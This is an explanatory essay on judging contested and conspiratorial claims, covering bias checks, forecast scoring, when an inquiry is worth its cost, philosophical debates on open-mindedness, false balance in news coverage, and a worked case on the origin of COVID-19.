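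One check is to swap the parties in the story. If a leaked email suggests that a governor's aides hid payments from a donor, a reader can imagine the same email about a governor from the other party and ask whether it would still seem as convincing or as trivial. There is good evidence of this kind of partisan bias. According to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, Americans more readily believed false stories that criticised the party they opposed. In Ireland, people were more likely to "remember" an invented scandal if it made the other side look bad.

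Neither finding shows that imagining the swap makes anyone more accurate. The check can also mislead if the two governors have different records. If one has twice been convicted of taking bribes, the accusation is more likely to be true from the start, whatever their party, so the imagined governor needs the same criminal record.

Considering the opposite has stronger support. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment with two new sets of instructions. Asking some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible made little difference. Others did not polarise when told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

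The resident applies this check when she asks whether she would still have trusted the water office's auditor if he had found altered entries. Her neighbour can do the same with the engineer's complaint. Looking for only two or three reasons why one might be wrong is probably best. In hindsight experiments by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, people asked to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently found this so hard that the actual outcome seemed more inevitable to them.

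Scoring old forecasts tests whether a person's confidence has been justified. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gave each of ten scandals an 80% chance of being confirmed within a year, and three were. Their score is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8², or 0.46. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

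The list has to include the accusations a person dismissed, or it can't reveal excess doubt. Given enough cases, scoring accusations against each party separately can reveal myside bias. In a series of forecasting tournaments on world politics, less than an hour of training in probability improved people's scores by about 6 to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. That supports practising with probabilities, but it doesn't show that keeping score makes anyone a better judge of conspiracies. Feedback on conspiracies is also slow, and MKUltra took about 20 years to come out, so it makes sense to forecast smaller events along the way, such as whether an audit will find altered entries.

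The last check is to guess what share of the public agrees with you about a theory, then look up a survey. In eight studies with 4,181 American adults, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that conspiracy believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time, although most participants agreed with them only 12% of the time. A bad guess suggests that someone has been hearing mostly from people who agree with them, and may be counting repetitions of one opinion as independent support. No study seems to have shown that learning the true figure changes what believers think of the theory.

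Guessing public opinion correctly would not count in the theory's favour either. Most Americans in the 2013 Gallup poll thought that Oswald had not acted alone, so a believer who guessed this would have been right without knowing anything more about who killed Kennedy.

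## Deciding whether a doubtful claim deserves investigation

Someone who has checked their reasoning for bias may still give a contested claim a low probability, such as 2%. They should not believe the claim, but they may have good reason to investigate it. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and investigating a claim one doubts can make sense in the same way.

### What an inquiry is worth

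Suppose a city council thinks there is a 2% chance that the water office is hiding contamination. An inquiry would cost $5,000 and, if there is a cover-up, would have a 50% chance of confirming it. Confirming it would let the council prevent illness, a benefit it values at $1,000,000. Assume for now that the inquiry never confirms a false claim.

**expected gain = P(claim is true) × P(inquiry confirms it, if true) × benefit of confirming it**

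The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, which is twice the cost. The council should therefore pay for the inquiry while remaining 98% confident that there is no cover-up.

The council should also expect the inquiry to find nothing. If 100 councils faced the same choice, about two would have a real cover-up, and the inquiries would confirm one of them. Together the councils would spend $500,000 and gain $1,000,000, although 99 of them would gain nothing.

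An inquiry that finds nothing lowers the credence to about 1%. If a second inquiry also had a 50% chance of confirming the claim if it is true, its expected gain would be about $5,050, barely more than its cost. A third would be worth only about $2,540, so the council should stop after the second. It should often stop sooner, because searching the same files again rarely has a 50% chance of finding what the first search missed.

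All these figures are guesses, but people who disagree about them can still reach the same decision. The inquiry is worth holding if the chance of a cover-up is above 1%, so a councillor who puts it at 2% and one who puts it at 30% should both vote for it.

### When an inquiry is not worth it

An inquiry is worthless if its result would be the same whether or not the claim is true. Asking the water office if it is hiding anything is one example, since the office would almost certainly say no either way. An inquiry is also worthless if the council has already decided to do nothing regardless of the result.

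False alarms can also make an investigation not worth doing. Suppose the inquiry wrongly confirms 5% of false claims, and each wrong finding does $200,000 of harm to innocent officials. If the claim has a 98% chance of being false, the expected harm is 0.98 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $9,800. Adding the $5,000 cost of the inquiry brings the total to $14,800, which is more than the expected gain of $10,000.

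An investigation can hurt people even if it never reaches a wrong verdict. In 1996 Richard Jewell, a security guard at the Atlanta Olympics, found a bomb and helped move people away from it. The press then reported that the FBI suspected him, and he lived under public suspicion for almost three months before prosecutors cleared him. The council can avoid most of this kind of harm by testing water samples before it names anybody.

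Rival claims can also make an investigation less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 2% chance that some plot lay behind a politician's death, but 100 incompatible theories name different plotters and nothing favours one over another. Each theory has a probability of 0.02%, so with the same costs and benefits as before, investigating one would have an expected gain of only $100. A test that bears on all the theories at once, such as a new post-mortem, might still be worthwhile.

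People can also easily abuse the formula by exaggerating the benefit. If somebody says a plot threatens a billion lives, an inquiry can look worthwhile at almost any probability. But a plot on that scale would normally need more people and more luck than a small one, so its prior probability should be much lower. Anyone can invent a rival plot with equally high stakes.

### What an open mind requires

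People often say that an open-minded person would look into a claim, but philosophers disagree about what open-mindedness is. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), quotes two of the main definitions. Jason Baehr defines open-minded people as willing and, within limits, able to step outside their usual point of view and take the merits of another seriously. Wayne Riggs defines them as aware that they are fallible and willing to acknowledge that any of their beliefs could be wrong.

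The resident's neighbour, who trusts the water office, could meet Riggs's condition by admitting he might be wrong to trust it. He could meet Baehr's only by considering the records as the engineer sees them and asking what would worry him if he had her experience. Neither definition requires him to think a cover-up is as likely as not.

Fantl defines you as open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to become less confident in your belief after you have spent time with the argument, found every step compelling and failed to find a flaw. The definition also requires that you not let prejudice, fear or wishful thinking keep you from being persuaded. He thinks that hearing the argument out is not enough, because a dogmatist can listen to every word and remain unmoved.

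Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether this is the best account of open-mindedness. One alternative is that an open-minded person only has to be willing to keep thinking. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that a scholar could spend a lifetime studying Zeno's arguments that nothing moves without being open to their conclusion. His point seems to apply to investigations too, since even a thorough one doesn't test a claim if no result could change the investigator's mind.

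*Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* defends open-mindedness as a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The research on partisan headlines described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, since people who scored high on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking favoured their own side as much as anyone else did. But the questionnaire may be a better measure of how open-minded people like to think they are than of how open-minded they actually are.

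### Fantl's case for closing one's mind

Fantl argues that people sometimes should not be open-minded, even about controversial subjects. One of his examples is an argument that Lee Harvey Oswald was acting under orders when he shot Kennedy. His reasoning has three steps.

1. A person can know that a claim is true despite meeting a counterargument in which they can find no flaw.
2. If a person knows something, they should do whatever it gives them decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should normally not drink from it.
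3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

If you know that Oswald acted alone, you know that any argument to the contrary is misleading, so it should not change your mind.

The first step is the most disputed. John Stuart Mill held that people who cannot refute the other side's reasons should suspend judgement, but this can't be true of every argument. Most people who see a trick proof that 1 equals 0 cannot find the hidden division by zero, but still know the conclusion is false. Fantl also imagines a murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He can't explain them, but he still knows that he did it.

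Controversial claims are harder because the people who disagree may have the same evidence. Fantl argues that failing to find a flaw in an argument means little when you lack the skill to find one. Someone who knows no statistics should not be surprised when a misleading statistical argument looks sound. Amateurs may therefore reasonably keep a belief despite a counterargument they can't fault, provided that the belief rests on evidence they can judge.

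Bayes' rule largely supports Fantl on this point. Suppose an amateur would miss the flaw in 90% of bad arguments in some field, while an expert would miss it in only 10%. For simplicity, suppose also that an argument for a plot is sound if the plot is real and flawed if it isn't. Finding no flaw then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for the amateur and 10 for the expert. If both started out 2% confident that the plot was real, the amateur's confidence should rise to about 2.2% and the expert's to about 17%. Fantl therefore goes slightly too far if he means that the amateur's confidence should not change at all.

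A more serious problem is that people who are wrong also think they know. A committed believer in the microchip theory could follow Fantl's three steps and refuse to consider any evidence that the vaccines contain no microchips. Fantl would correctly reply that the believer doesn't know the theory is true, because it is false. But this can't help the believer, because a false conviction feels just like knowledge to the person who holds it. Fantl accepts that his advice is complete only for people who can work out what they know. According to a review in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, his view also makes knowledge of controversial claims "rather easy to acquire".

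The philosopher Heather Battaly defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. She thinks it is usually a vice, but that it can be a virtue for someone who already knows the truth and lives among falsehoods and unreliable sources, because engaging with all of them would mostly make that person lose knowledge. A historian surrounded by state propaganda, for example, might do well to stop listening to it. But this defence faces the same difficulty, because a QAnon follower also believes that the news media are a hostile environment full of lies.

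Fantl opens his book with Bertrand Russell's practical reply to such arguments. Russell accepted that open-mindedness has limits in theory, but said he would almost always recommend it in practice because people have so little of it.

### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke noticed that knowing something seems to justify ignoring all future evidence against it. Suppose the resident knows that the water is clean. If it is clean, any evidence that it is contaminated must be misleading. She should ignore evidence she knows is misleading, so it seems she can decide today to ignore any report of contamination tomorrow. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion is plainly bad advice.

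Gilbert Harman, who published the puzzle in 1973, answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose that tomorrow a good laboratory reports lead in the water because somebody has mixed up the samples. Once the resident has read the report, she no longer has enough evidence to know that the water is clean. She therefore no longer knows that the report is misleading, and has no reason to ignore it. If she was 99% confident that the water was clean, and the report is 100 times as likely if there is lead in the water as if there is none, she should now think the water is about as likely to be contaminated as clean.

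Harman's answer deals only with evidence a person already has, so the resident might still try to protect her knowledge by refusing to read the report. That would be a mistake, because reading it takes a few minutes, and if she is wrong about the water, not reading it could make her ill. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that, for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best available action, evidence never makes the expected outcome worse if gathering it takes no resources.

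Unlike most philosophers, Fantl thinks that people should sometimes disregard an argument because they know its conclusion is false. He can still accept that evidence sometimes destroys knowledge, because he thinks many counterarguments are too weak to do so. The disagreement is then about particular cases. An ingenious argument that an amateur can't assess should hardly weaken what they know, but a laboratory report or an authenticated document often should. In February 1971, somebody could reasonably have been unmoved by a clever speech about FBI spying, but not by the Media files the following month.

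### Alexander and Kavanagh on ivermectin

In 2023 two writers disagreed publicly about whether it helps to examine a discredited claim in detail. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, and Christopher Kavanagh is an academic who co-hosts a podcast about online gurus. The dispute concerned ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms that many people promoted as a treatment for COVID-19 while accusing health authorities of suppressing it.

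As Alexander explains in *Response To Alexandros Contra Me On Ivermectin*, most studies available in November 2021 had found that ivermectin helped, but a few large and well-regarded ones had not, and leading doctors thought it didn't work. He reviewed 29 studies listed on a website that promoted the drug. A few seemed fraudulent and many others badly done, but some strong studies still appeared to show a benefit. He eventually attributed the favourable results to fraud, poor methods, journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and perhaps the drug's effect on patients who also had worms.

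Kavanagh mocked Alexander for writing 25,000 words on the subject. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander takes Kavanagh to be arguing that merely weighing the evidence suggests both sides have a case, and that health authorities would have adopted the drug if studies had supported it. He replies that about thirty studies did support it and several countries adopted it. Anyone who had seen those studies would not believe a critic who said there was no evidence.

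Alexander had been in that position. As a teenager he believed in a lost civilisation like Atlantis, partly because of supposed pyramids under the sea. He learned to dive, visited one of the sites and saw something that looked just like a pyramid. The sceptics he read called believers stupid or racist, but none explained the pyramids. It took him about five years to learn that natural processes can produce rocks that look very artificial, and to notice that books about Atlantis contradicted one another about where and when it existed.

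Alexander also thinks that claims on which experts agree are useful for practicing how to weigh evidence. People can compare their answer with the experts' and, if the two differ, look for their mistake. They will need the skill when it is unclear what the experts think. For example, Alexander once found two news articles that took opposite sides on whether a severe premenstrual disorder was a product of culture. Each cited about five studies and accused the other side of sexism.

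The best argument on the other side is that a refutation can raise suspicions in people who had never heard the claim. Suppose a detailed refutation reaches 100,000 readers, of whom 100 already believe the theory. If it persuades half of the believers to drop the theory but leaves 1% of the other readers thinking it may be partly true, there are 50 fewer believers and about 1,000 people with new suspicions. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for Alexander's review, so the numbers only illustrate how the disagreement depends on who reads a refutation and how often it changes their minds in each direction.

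Alexander probably has the better case on ivermectin, because senators and prominent doctors had already made the claim famous. The AI dialogues also suggest that specific facts weaken existing beliefs much more than appeals without facts do. But those experiments tested people who already held or knew of a theory, so they don't show that refuting an obscure one in detail does more good than harm. Kavanagh's worry is mainly about what to publish, and someone can investigate a claim without publicizing it.

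Alexander does not recommend doubting experts in general. In what appears to be his own comment under *On Investigating Conspiracy Theories*, he says he struggles to find claims that turned out to be true after nearly all the relevant experts had studied them closely and rejected them as conspiracy theories. Another commenter objects that ivermectin did not belong in that group at first, since early reviews of the studies had favoured it. This is a good objection, and it means that whether a claim deserves investigation can depend on the date. In early 2021 ivermectin deserved large trials, which later found no significant benefit.

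People can also discuss a theory without investigating it. McCormick argues in *Engaging with "Fringe" Beliefs* (2023) that there are often good reasons to talk to people who believe debunked theories, even with no intention of changing one's own mind. Fantl doubts that many people can do this honestly and effectively. A friend who believes in QAnon wants someone to go through the evidence point by point, and may lose interest on learning that the other person won't reconsider. Pretending to be undecided would be deceptive. Someone who really gives the claim a 2% chance has an easier task, since they can say so and explain what would raise that figure.

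### Arguments too clever to judge

Alexander has also defended refusing to accept a convincing argument. His essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed catastrophes in the solar system. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to Alexander at first, then his critics did, then the replies to those critics, and so on for several more rounds.

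Alexander escaped by reading other eccentric historians. Many were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the sinking of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to accept what professional archaeologists think. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness.

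Alexander is right that if false arguments in some field convince you as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change your credence. But it does not follow that he should refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument was right, as he says he would. A credence of 2% should remain at 2%, which may be high enough to justify an inquiry by somebody with the right skills.

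He limits the attitude to fields he knows little about and to subjects notorious for deceptive arguments. He is also glad that some people lack it. They are more likely to fall for someone like Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria caused ulcers, a patient had little reason to be convinced, but a specialist who could grow the bacteria had good reason to check. So whether a claim deserves investigation depends partly on who hears it.

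### When to reopen a question

The best reason to reopen a settled question is new evidence that is independent of the old. If a second engineer takes her own samples and finds contamination, the water office's earlier clean records no longer settle the question. A documentary that only repeats the first engineer's complaint is not a reason to reopen it.

A question can also reopen because the old answer loses its support. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* points out that most people who reject a conspiracy theory rely on a source they trust, because they can't evaluate the evidence themselves. Suppose an auditor's clean report lowered the resident's credence in a cover-up from 10% to 1%, and she then learns that he never opened the logs. Her credence should return to 10%, and should go higher only if his failure is itself a sign of a cover-up.

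In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its laboratory examiners had given flawed testimony about hair comparisons in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed by then. This was a good reason to re-examine the defendants' convictions, although it did not show that they were innocent, since there was often other evidence against them.

A cheap and decisive test can justify an inquiry even when nothing else has changed. President Zachary Taylor died suddenly in 1850, and some people suspected that supporters of slavery had poisoned him with arsenic. Most historians doubted the theory, but testing it would cost little, could come out either way and would harm nobody living. In 1991 Kentucky officials opened his tomb and took samples of hair and nails, which retain arsenic for centuries. The tests found far too little arsenic to have killed him.

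By contrast, a question should usually stay closed if supporters offer only evidence that investigators have already examined, or if they have changed the theory so that no test could count against it. The case for leaving it closed is stronger when an inquiry would hurt people who are almost certainly innocent. After a gunman murdered 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, some people claimed that the shooting was staged. Self-appointed investigators harassed the parents and demanded proof that their children had existed. The evidence for the murders was already overwhelming, so these investigators could discover almost nothing, and they did great harm.

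A closed question can be reopened. When the council ends its inquiry into the water office, it can record what it checked, which sources it relied on and what findings would make it look again. If somebody later brings new samples, the council can compare them with that record instead of arguing from the beginning.

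## Presenting a contested claim without giving every side equal standing

When the council finishes its inquiry into the water office, somebody has to explain the findings to the town. Reporters, teachers, forum moderators and friends often do the same for people who won't study a dispute themselves. They can mislead an audience by making a weak claim look strong, or by using a label that stops people from discussing it.

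### Why equal time misleads

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. It can happen even when every statement is true. Suppose 97 of 100 specialists accept a claim, and a television programme interviews one specialist from each side. Viewers could see the same pairing if the specialists had split 50 to 50, so they learn almost nothing from it about how much support each view has.

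Viewers tend to treat two opposing guests as a representative sample of opinion. In SESP Magazine's *‘Both’ Sides Now* (2022), the psychologist David Rapp warns that setting two sources against each other can misrepresent how many people, and how much evidence, support each side. Reporters often lack the time or expertise to check a scientific claim, so it is understandable that they quote both sides instead.

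The best-known evidence of false balance comes from climate news. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans contribute to global warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that the warming is entirely natural. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, and this coverage was closest to what climate scientists thought.

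False balance appears to have become much less common since that study, though people still cite it as though it described today's news. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), an update that Maxwell Boykoff later worked on, covered 17 newspapers in five countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% described them accurately, about 6% were falsely balanced, and 4% denied or played down the human contribution. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the update included letters and editorials and left out The Wall Street Journal, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a fall in false balance from 53% to about 6%.

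False balance still occurs. In September 2025, President Trump warned that taking paracetamol during pregnancy could cause autism. According to the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, news coverage presented the warning and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides. The review gives no figure for how many reports did so.

### One comment from each side

An obvious remedy is to tell the audience how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this is enough. Each of 393 Americans read one statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

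The economists largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. They were split on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed.

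Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and knew that this was how Koehler had chosen the comments. The comments should have made no difference to what participants thought of the panel. One question, for instance, asked how likely two randomly chosen panel members were to share an opinion, which anyone could work out from the percentages:

**carbon tax: 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87**

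**minimum wage: 0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36² ≈ 0.35**

Yet people who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists on the two statements where agreement was high. They were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough on those statements to guide government policy. The comments had little effect on how people judged the statements that did divide the panel.

The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement. In three similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt before judging the film. Koehler suggests it might therefore be stronger in real news, where a vivid quotation can attract more attention than a statistic. But the experiments avoided topics on which people already had strong opinions, so they don't show how a committed believer or doubter would react.

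Koehler offers several possible explanations without testing them. One is that people are bad at taking into account how somebody chose an example. In a 1980 study, people who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even when they knew he was unusually cruel.

### Repairing the damage

A weight-of-evidence statement tells the audience which view most of the evidence and experts support. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness is Flawed*, tested such a statement in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when they also read a climate scientist's view. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a statement about the broader consensus showed no such drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose.

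This could still be consistent with Koehler, whose participants misjudged the panel despite having exact numbers. Koehler compared them with people who saw the same numbers without any comments. A statement could undo the damage from a contrarian's view and still leave readers less sure of the consensus than if they had read it alone.

Telling an audience where the evidence lies works better than inviting more scientists. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Five defenders of the vaccine against one opponent did no better than three against three, even when all of them spoke. A short text explaining false balance, shown before the debate, reduced the harm to people's willingness to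 get vaccinated. A rebuttal generally helped more, and the opponent did the most damage when the defenders stayed silent.

The benefit of a weight-of-evidence statement can also fade when people see new misinformation. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 207 Americans learned that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. A week later, some of them saw a discredited petition against that view, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 scientists. Those who saw it then estimated the agreement at 83% on average, compared with 90% among those who did not.

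Learning what experts think doesn't necessarily change what people want to do. In the vaccination studies reported in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, messages about expert opinion raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 percentage points, but there was no evidence that this increased support for vaccination. Still, someone describing a dispute has largely succeeded if the audience ends up with an accurate picture of it.

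### What the label "conspiracy theory" does

The opposite mistake is to label a claim a "conspiracy theory" without giving the audience a reason to doubt it. Michael Wood found no sign that the label lowers belief, whether he compared it with "corruption allegation" or the more neutral "idea". In a 2016 experiment, he described a list of real and speculative plots to some people as "conspiracy theories" and to others as "ideas", and the wording made little difference to how likely people found them.

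Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the comparison between "conspiracy theories" and "ideas" with 170 Americans. They asked seven questions about each statement, including whether participants agreed with it and whether people would ridicule someone for believing it. Only one of 14 comparisons showed a significant difference, which is about what chance would produce.

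One possible explanation is that people supply the label themselves. Of the participants who had read about "ideas", 42 later remembered them as "conspiracy theories". But the analysis still found no effect of the label after excluding people who misremembered the wording. The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect reliably, so it doesn't rule one out.

Three further studies tested whether disbelieving a claim makes people more likely to call it a conspiracy theory. Among 199 British students, those who believed a statement less were slightly more likely to call it one. Two experiments with about 150 Americans each varied how plausible the statements were. In one pair of statements, the Malaysian government was hiding what happened to Flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014. In the more plausible version, North Korea had hijacked the aircraft, and in the less plausible one, a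 black hole had consumed it. Participants were more willing to call the less plausible statements conspiracy theories.

So the label seems to express disbelief more than cause it. Douglas and colleagues suggest that listeners may know this and discount the label as a sign of the speaker's bias. The label might even attract some people to a theory. In *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing*, Young mentions evidence that some people prefer theories they think are unpopular because believing them makes them feel special.

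The label "conspiracy theory" could still silence people without changing their minds. In a French study, researchers asked people to write either in support of conspiracy theories about the 2015 Charlie Hebdo shooting or against them, and those asked to support them were more afraid of social exclusion. The researchers used the label with both groups, so we can't tell whether people feared the label or feared defending an unpopular idea.

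### When a dismissed claim gains support

The best argument against using the label "conspiracy theory" to end a discussion is that misusing it can make readers lose trust. Suppose a newspaper applies the label to 90% of false allegations but only 5% of true ones. The label is then strong evidence against a claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.06. If readers discover that the newspaper actually applies it to 60% of true allegations, the ratio is about 0.67 and the label is only weak evidence. Readers may also start to doubt the newspaper's sound verdicts.

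In an interview with van Prooijen, the philosopher Nikil Mukerji describes warning about COVID-19 early in the pandemic and having to explain to journalists that he was passing on data from researchers in Asia, not spreading a conspiracy theory. His warning soon became the mainstream view. Van Prooijen accepts that the label "conspiracy theory" can "smother valid criticism" and advises care with it when there is no clear evidence either way. People also argue about whether the lab-leak hypothesis about the origin of COVID-19 was dismissed too early.

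Saying nothing about a claim's weak support misinforms people. In Schmid's debates, when defenders stayed silent, the audience heard only the opponent's account. A teacher lets her students down if she is too afraid of sounding dismissive to say that the Moon landings happened.

Both points seem right, and they don't conflict. A speaker can say that a claim is very unlikely and explain why without using the label. Someone who gives a claim a 5% chance and says what evidence would raise that estimate has much less to retract if the evidence appears.

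### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Equal treatment is often right when people disagree about values. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, thought reporters should give competing views equal weight on political and social questions, but that doing so on scientific questions causes problems.

According to Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), *Balance as bias* did not separate scientific questions from policy questions. Boykoff and Boykoff measured coverage of what to do about warming as well as coverage of its causes, and they treated the need for immediate, mandatory action as part of the scientific consensus. Scientists can estimate the damage a delay would cause, but people also have to decide how much to pay now to protect others later. Inkstain accepts that the study found a real problem in how newspapers described the science.

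A useful test is whether the disagreement would survive if both sides accepted the same facts. In Koehler's materials, for example, most of the economists on a panel agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers overall. One who disagreed wrote that "Efficiency is NOT the same as welfare!" and that some people would lose, but thought it was probably a good policy. Counting that economist as a dissenter on the facts would exaggerate the panel's disagreement about them.

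Many disputes involve both facts and values. If a town's water is contaminated, residents can reasonably disagree about whether to pay for new pipes by raising taxes or by closing a library, and each side should get a fair hearing. But a speaker who opposes new pipes on the grounds that the laboratory invented its results is making a factual claim, which needs evidence.

### Five steps for describing a dispute

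1. **State the claim in words its defenders would accept.** "Officials hid contamination to avoid a repair bill" is fairer than "the mayor is poisoning us". Once is usually enough. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, a single repetition made such claims seem truer even to people who accepted climate science.
2. **Say how probable the claim is, and on what evidence.** A headcount of experts isn't enough by itself. Landrum and Slater quote the researcher John Cook's objection that climate science rests on "empirical measurements, not a show of hands".
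3. **Name the strongest point against your own verdict.** Say how much it matters as well, because Koehler's results suggest that people can give a lone dissenting point too much weight.
4. **Say what would change your verdict.** This gives people who disagree something to look for, and makes it harder to ignore if they find it.
5. **Separate the facts from the values.** Give the evidence on the first and a fair hearing to the main positions on the second.

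Nobody seems to have tested these steps together. The experiments mostly support the second. The third may increase doubt in the short run, but people who first hear a good objection from a believer may wonder why nobody else mentioned it.

The table applies the steps to two claims. The evidence is strongly against the first, that NASA faked the first Moon landing. The second, an invented claim about the water office, is open because two engineers have complained independently, which makes a cover-up about as likely as not, as in the earlier calculation.

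| Wording | The Moon landing | The water office |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | "NASA says it landed people on the Moon in 1969. Critics say it filmed the landing in a studio." | "Two engineers say the water office faked its tests. The office says it did not." |
| Dismissive | "That's just a conspiracy theory." | "That's just a conspiracy theory." |
| Proportionate | "Some people think NASA filmed the 1969 landing in a studio. This is almost certainly false. Laboratories in many countries have studied the rocks that the Apollo crews brought back, and the Soviet Union never disputed the landings. NASA did erase its original tapes of the first moonwalk, but recordings of the broadcast survive. Good evidence that the rocks came from Earth would reopen the question." | "Two engineers, working separately, say the water office faked its tests to hide contamination. This is about as likely as not.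 Their accounts agree, but neither has produced the altered records, and the office denies it. An auditor will examine the logs next month. Altered entries would make the claim very likely, and clean logs would make it unlikely." |

The balanced wording does more harm in the Moon case, where it hides how one-sided the evidence is. In the water office case, it gives roughly the right impression but leaves out why the claim is uncertain and when residents might learn more. The dismissive wording happens to be right about the Moon, but it gives doubters no reason to change their minds. In the water office case, it could discourage residents from testing their water when there is an even chance that something is wrong with it.

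## A worked case: the origin of COVID-19

The origin of COVID-19 is a real dispute with messier evidence than the invented water office examples, and careful people who use the same methods reach opposite conclusions about it. The disease was first detected in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. By May 2023, countries had reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), which estimates the true toll at 20 million or more.

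### Separating the claims

People use "lab leak" for several claims that predict different evidence.

| Claim | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| Spillover: an animal infected a person, with no research involved | Infected animals, or traces of them, on farms or in markets |
| Accident with a natural virus: a researcher caught it while collecting samples or in the laboratory | The virus in a laboratory's freezers or files, and early cases among staff |
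| Accident with an altered virus | The same, plus records of the alteration |
| Deliberate release | Signs of planning and a motive |
| Concealment: officials hid evidence | Missing or altered records, whatever the origin |

Only the last two allege a conspiracy. An accident does not require one, but no laboratory record of the virus has surfaced, so people who believe in an accident usually have to claim that somebody is hiding the records. That brings the accident claims close to conspiracy claims, although a few scientists and officials in an authoritarian state might be enough to keep such a secret.

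Deliberate release is by far the least likely of the five. Nobody has produced good evidence for it, and it is hard to see why anyone would start an epidemic in their own city. American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin in 2021, but they agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

The claim of concealment is the best supported. WHO (2025) reports that it asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety in the city's laboratories, and that China had shared none of this. But a government embarrassed by its wildlife trade would also have a reason to withhold evidence. If officials would withhold it 95% of the time after a leak and 80% of the time after a spillover, the likelihood ratio in favor of a leak is only about 1.2.

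### How the versions merged in 2020

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Rumours of a biological weapon were circulating, but many readers took the letter to cover laboratory accidents as well. Its organiser, Peter Daszak, headed the EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The journal did not publish a fuller statement of his interests until June 2021.

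A month after the letter, five virologists published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. Most of their arguments concerned features of the virus's genome that they thought no engineer would have chosen. Those arguments count against the virus having been altered in a laboratory, but they have little bearing on whether a natural virus escaped from one. They nevertheless wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

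They had been less sure in private. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (Weissman, 2026) quotes messages that congressional investigators later published. One of the five, Robert Garry, wrote of an unusual insertion in the genome, "I just can't figure out how this gets accomplished in nature." Another, Edward Holmes, wrote on 10 February that the virus seemed "pre-adapted for human spread since the get go". Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* that the group privately put the odds at 50-50 and agreed to obscure this, which he counts as a conspiracy. The virologists deny it and say that new evidence, including related viruses in pangolins, changed their minds.

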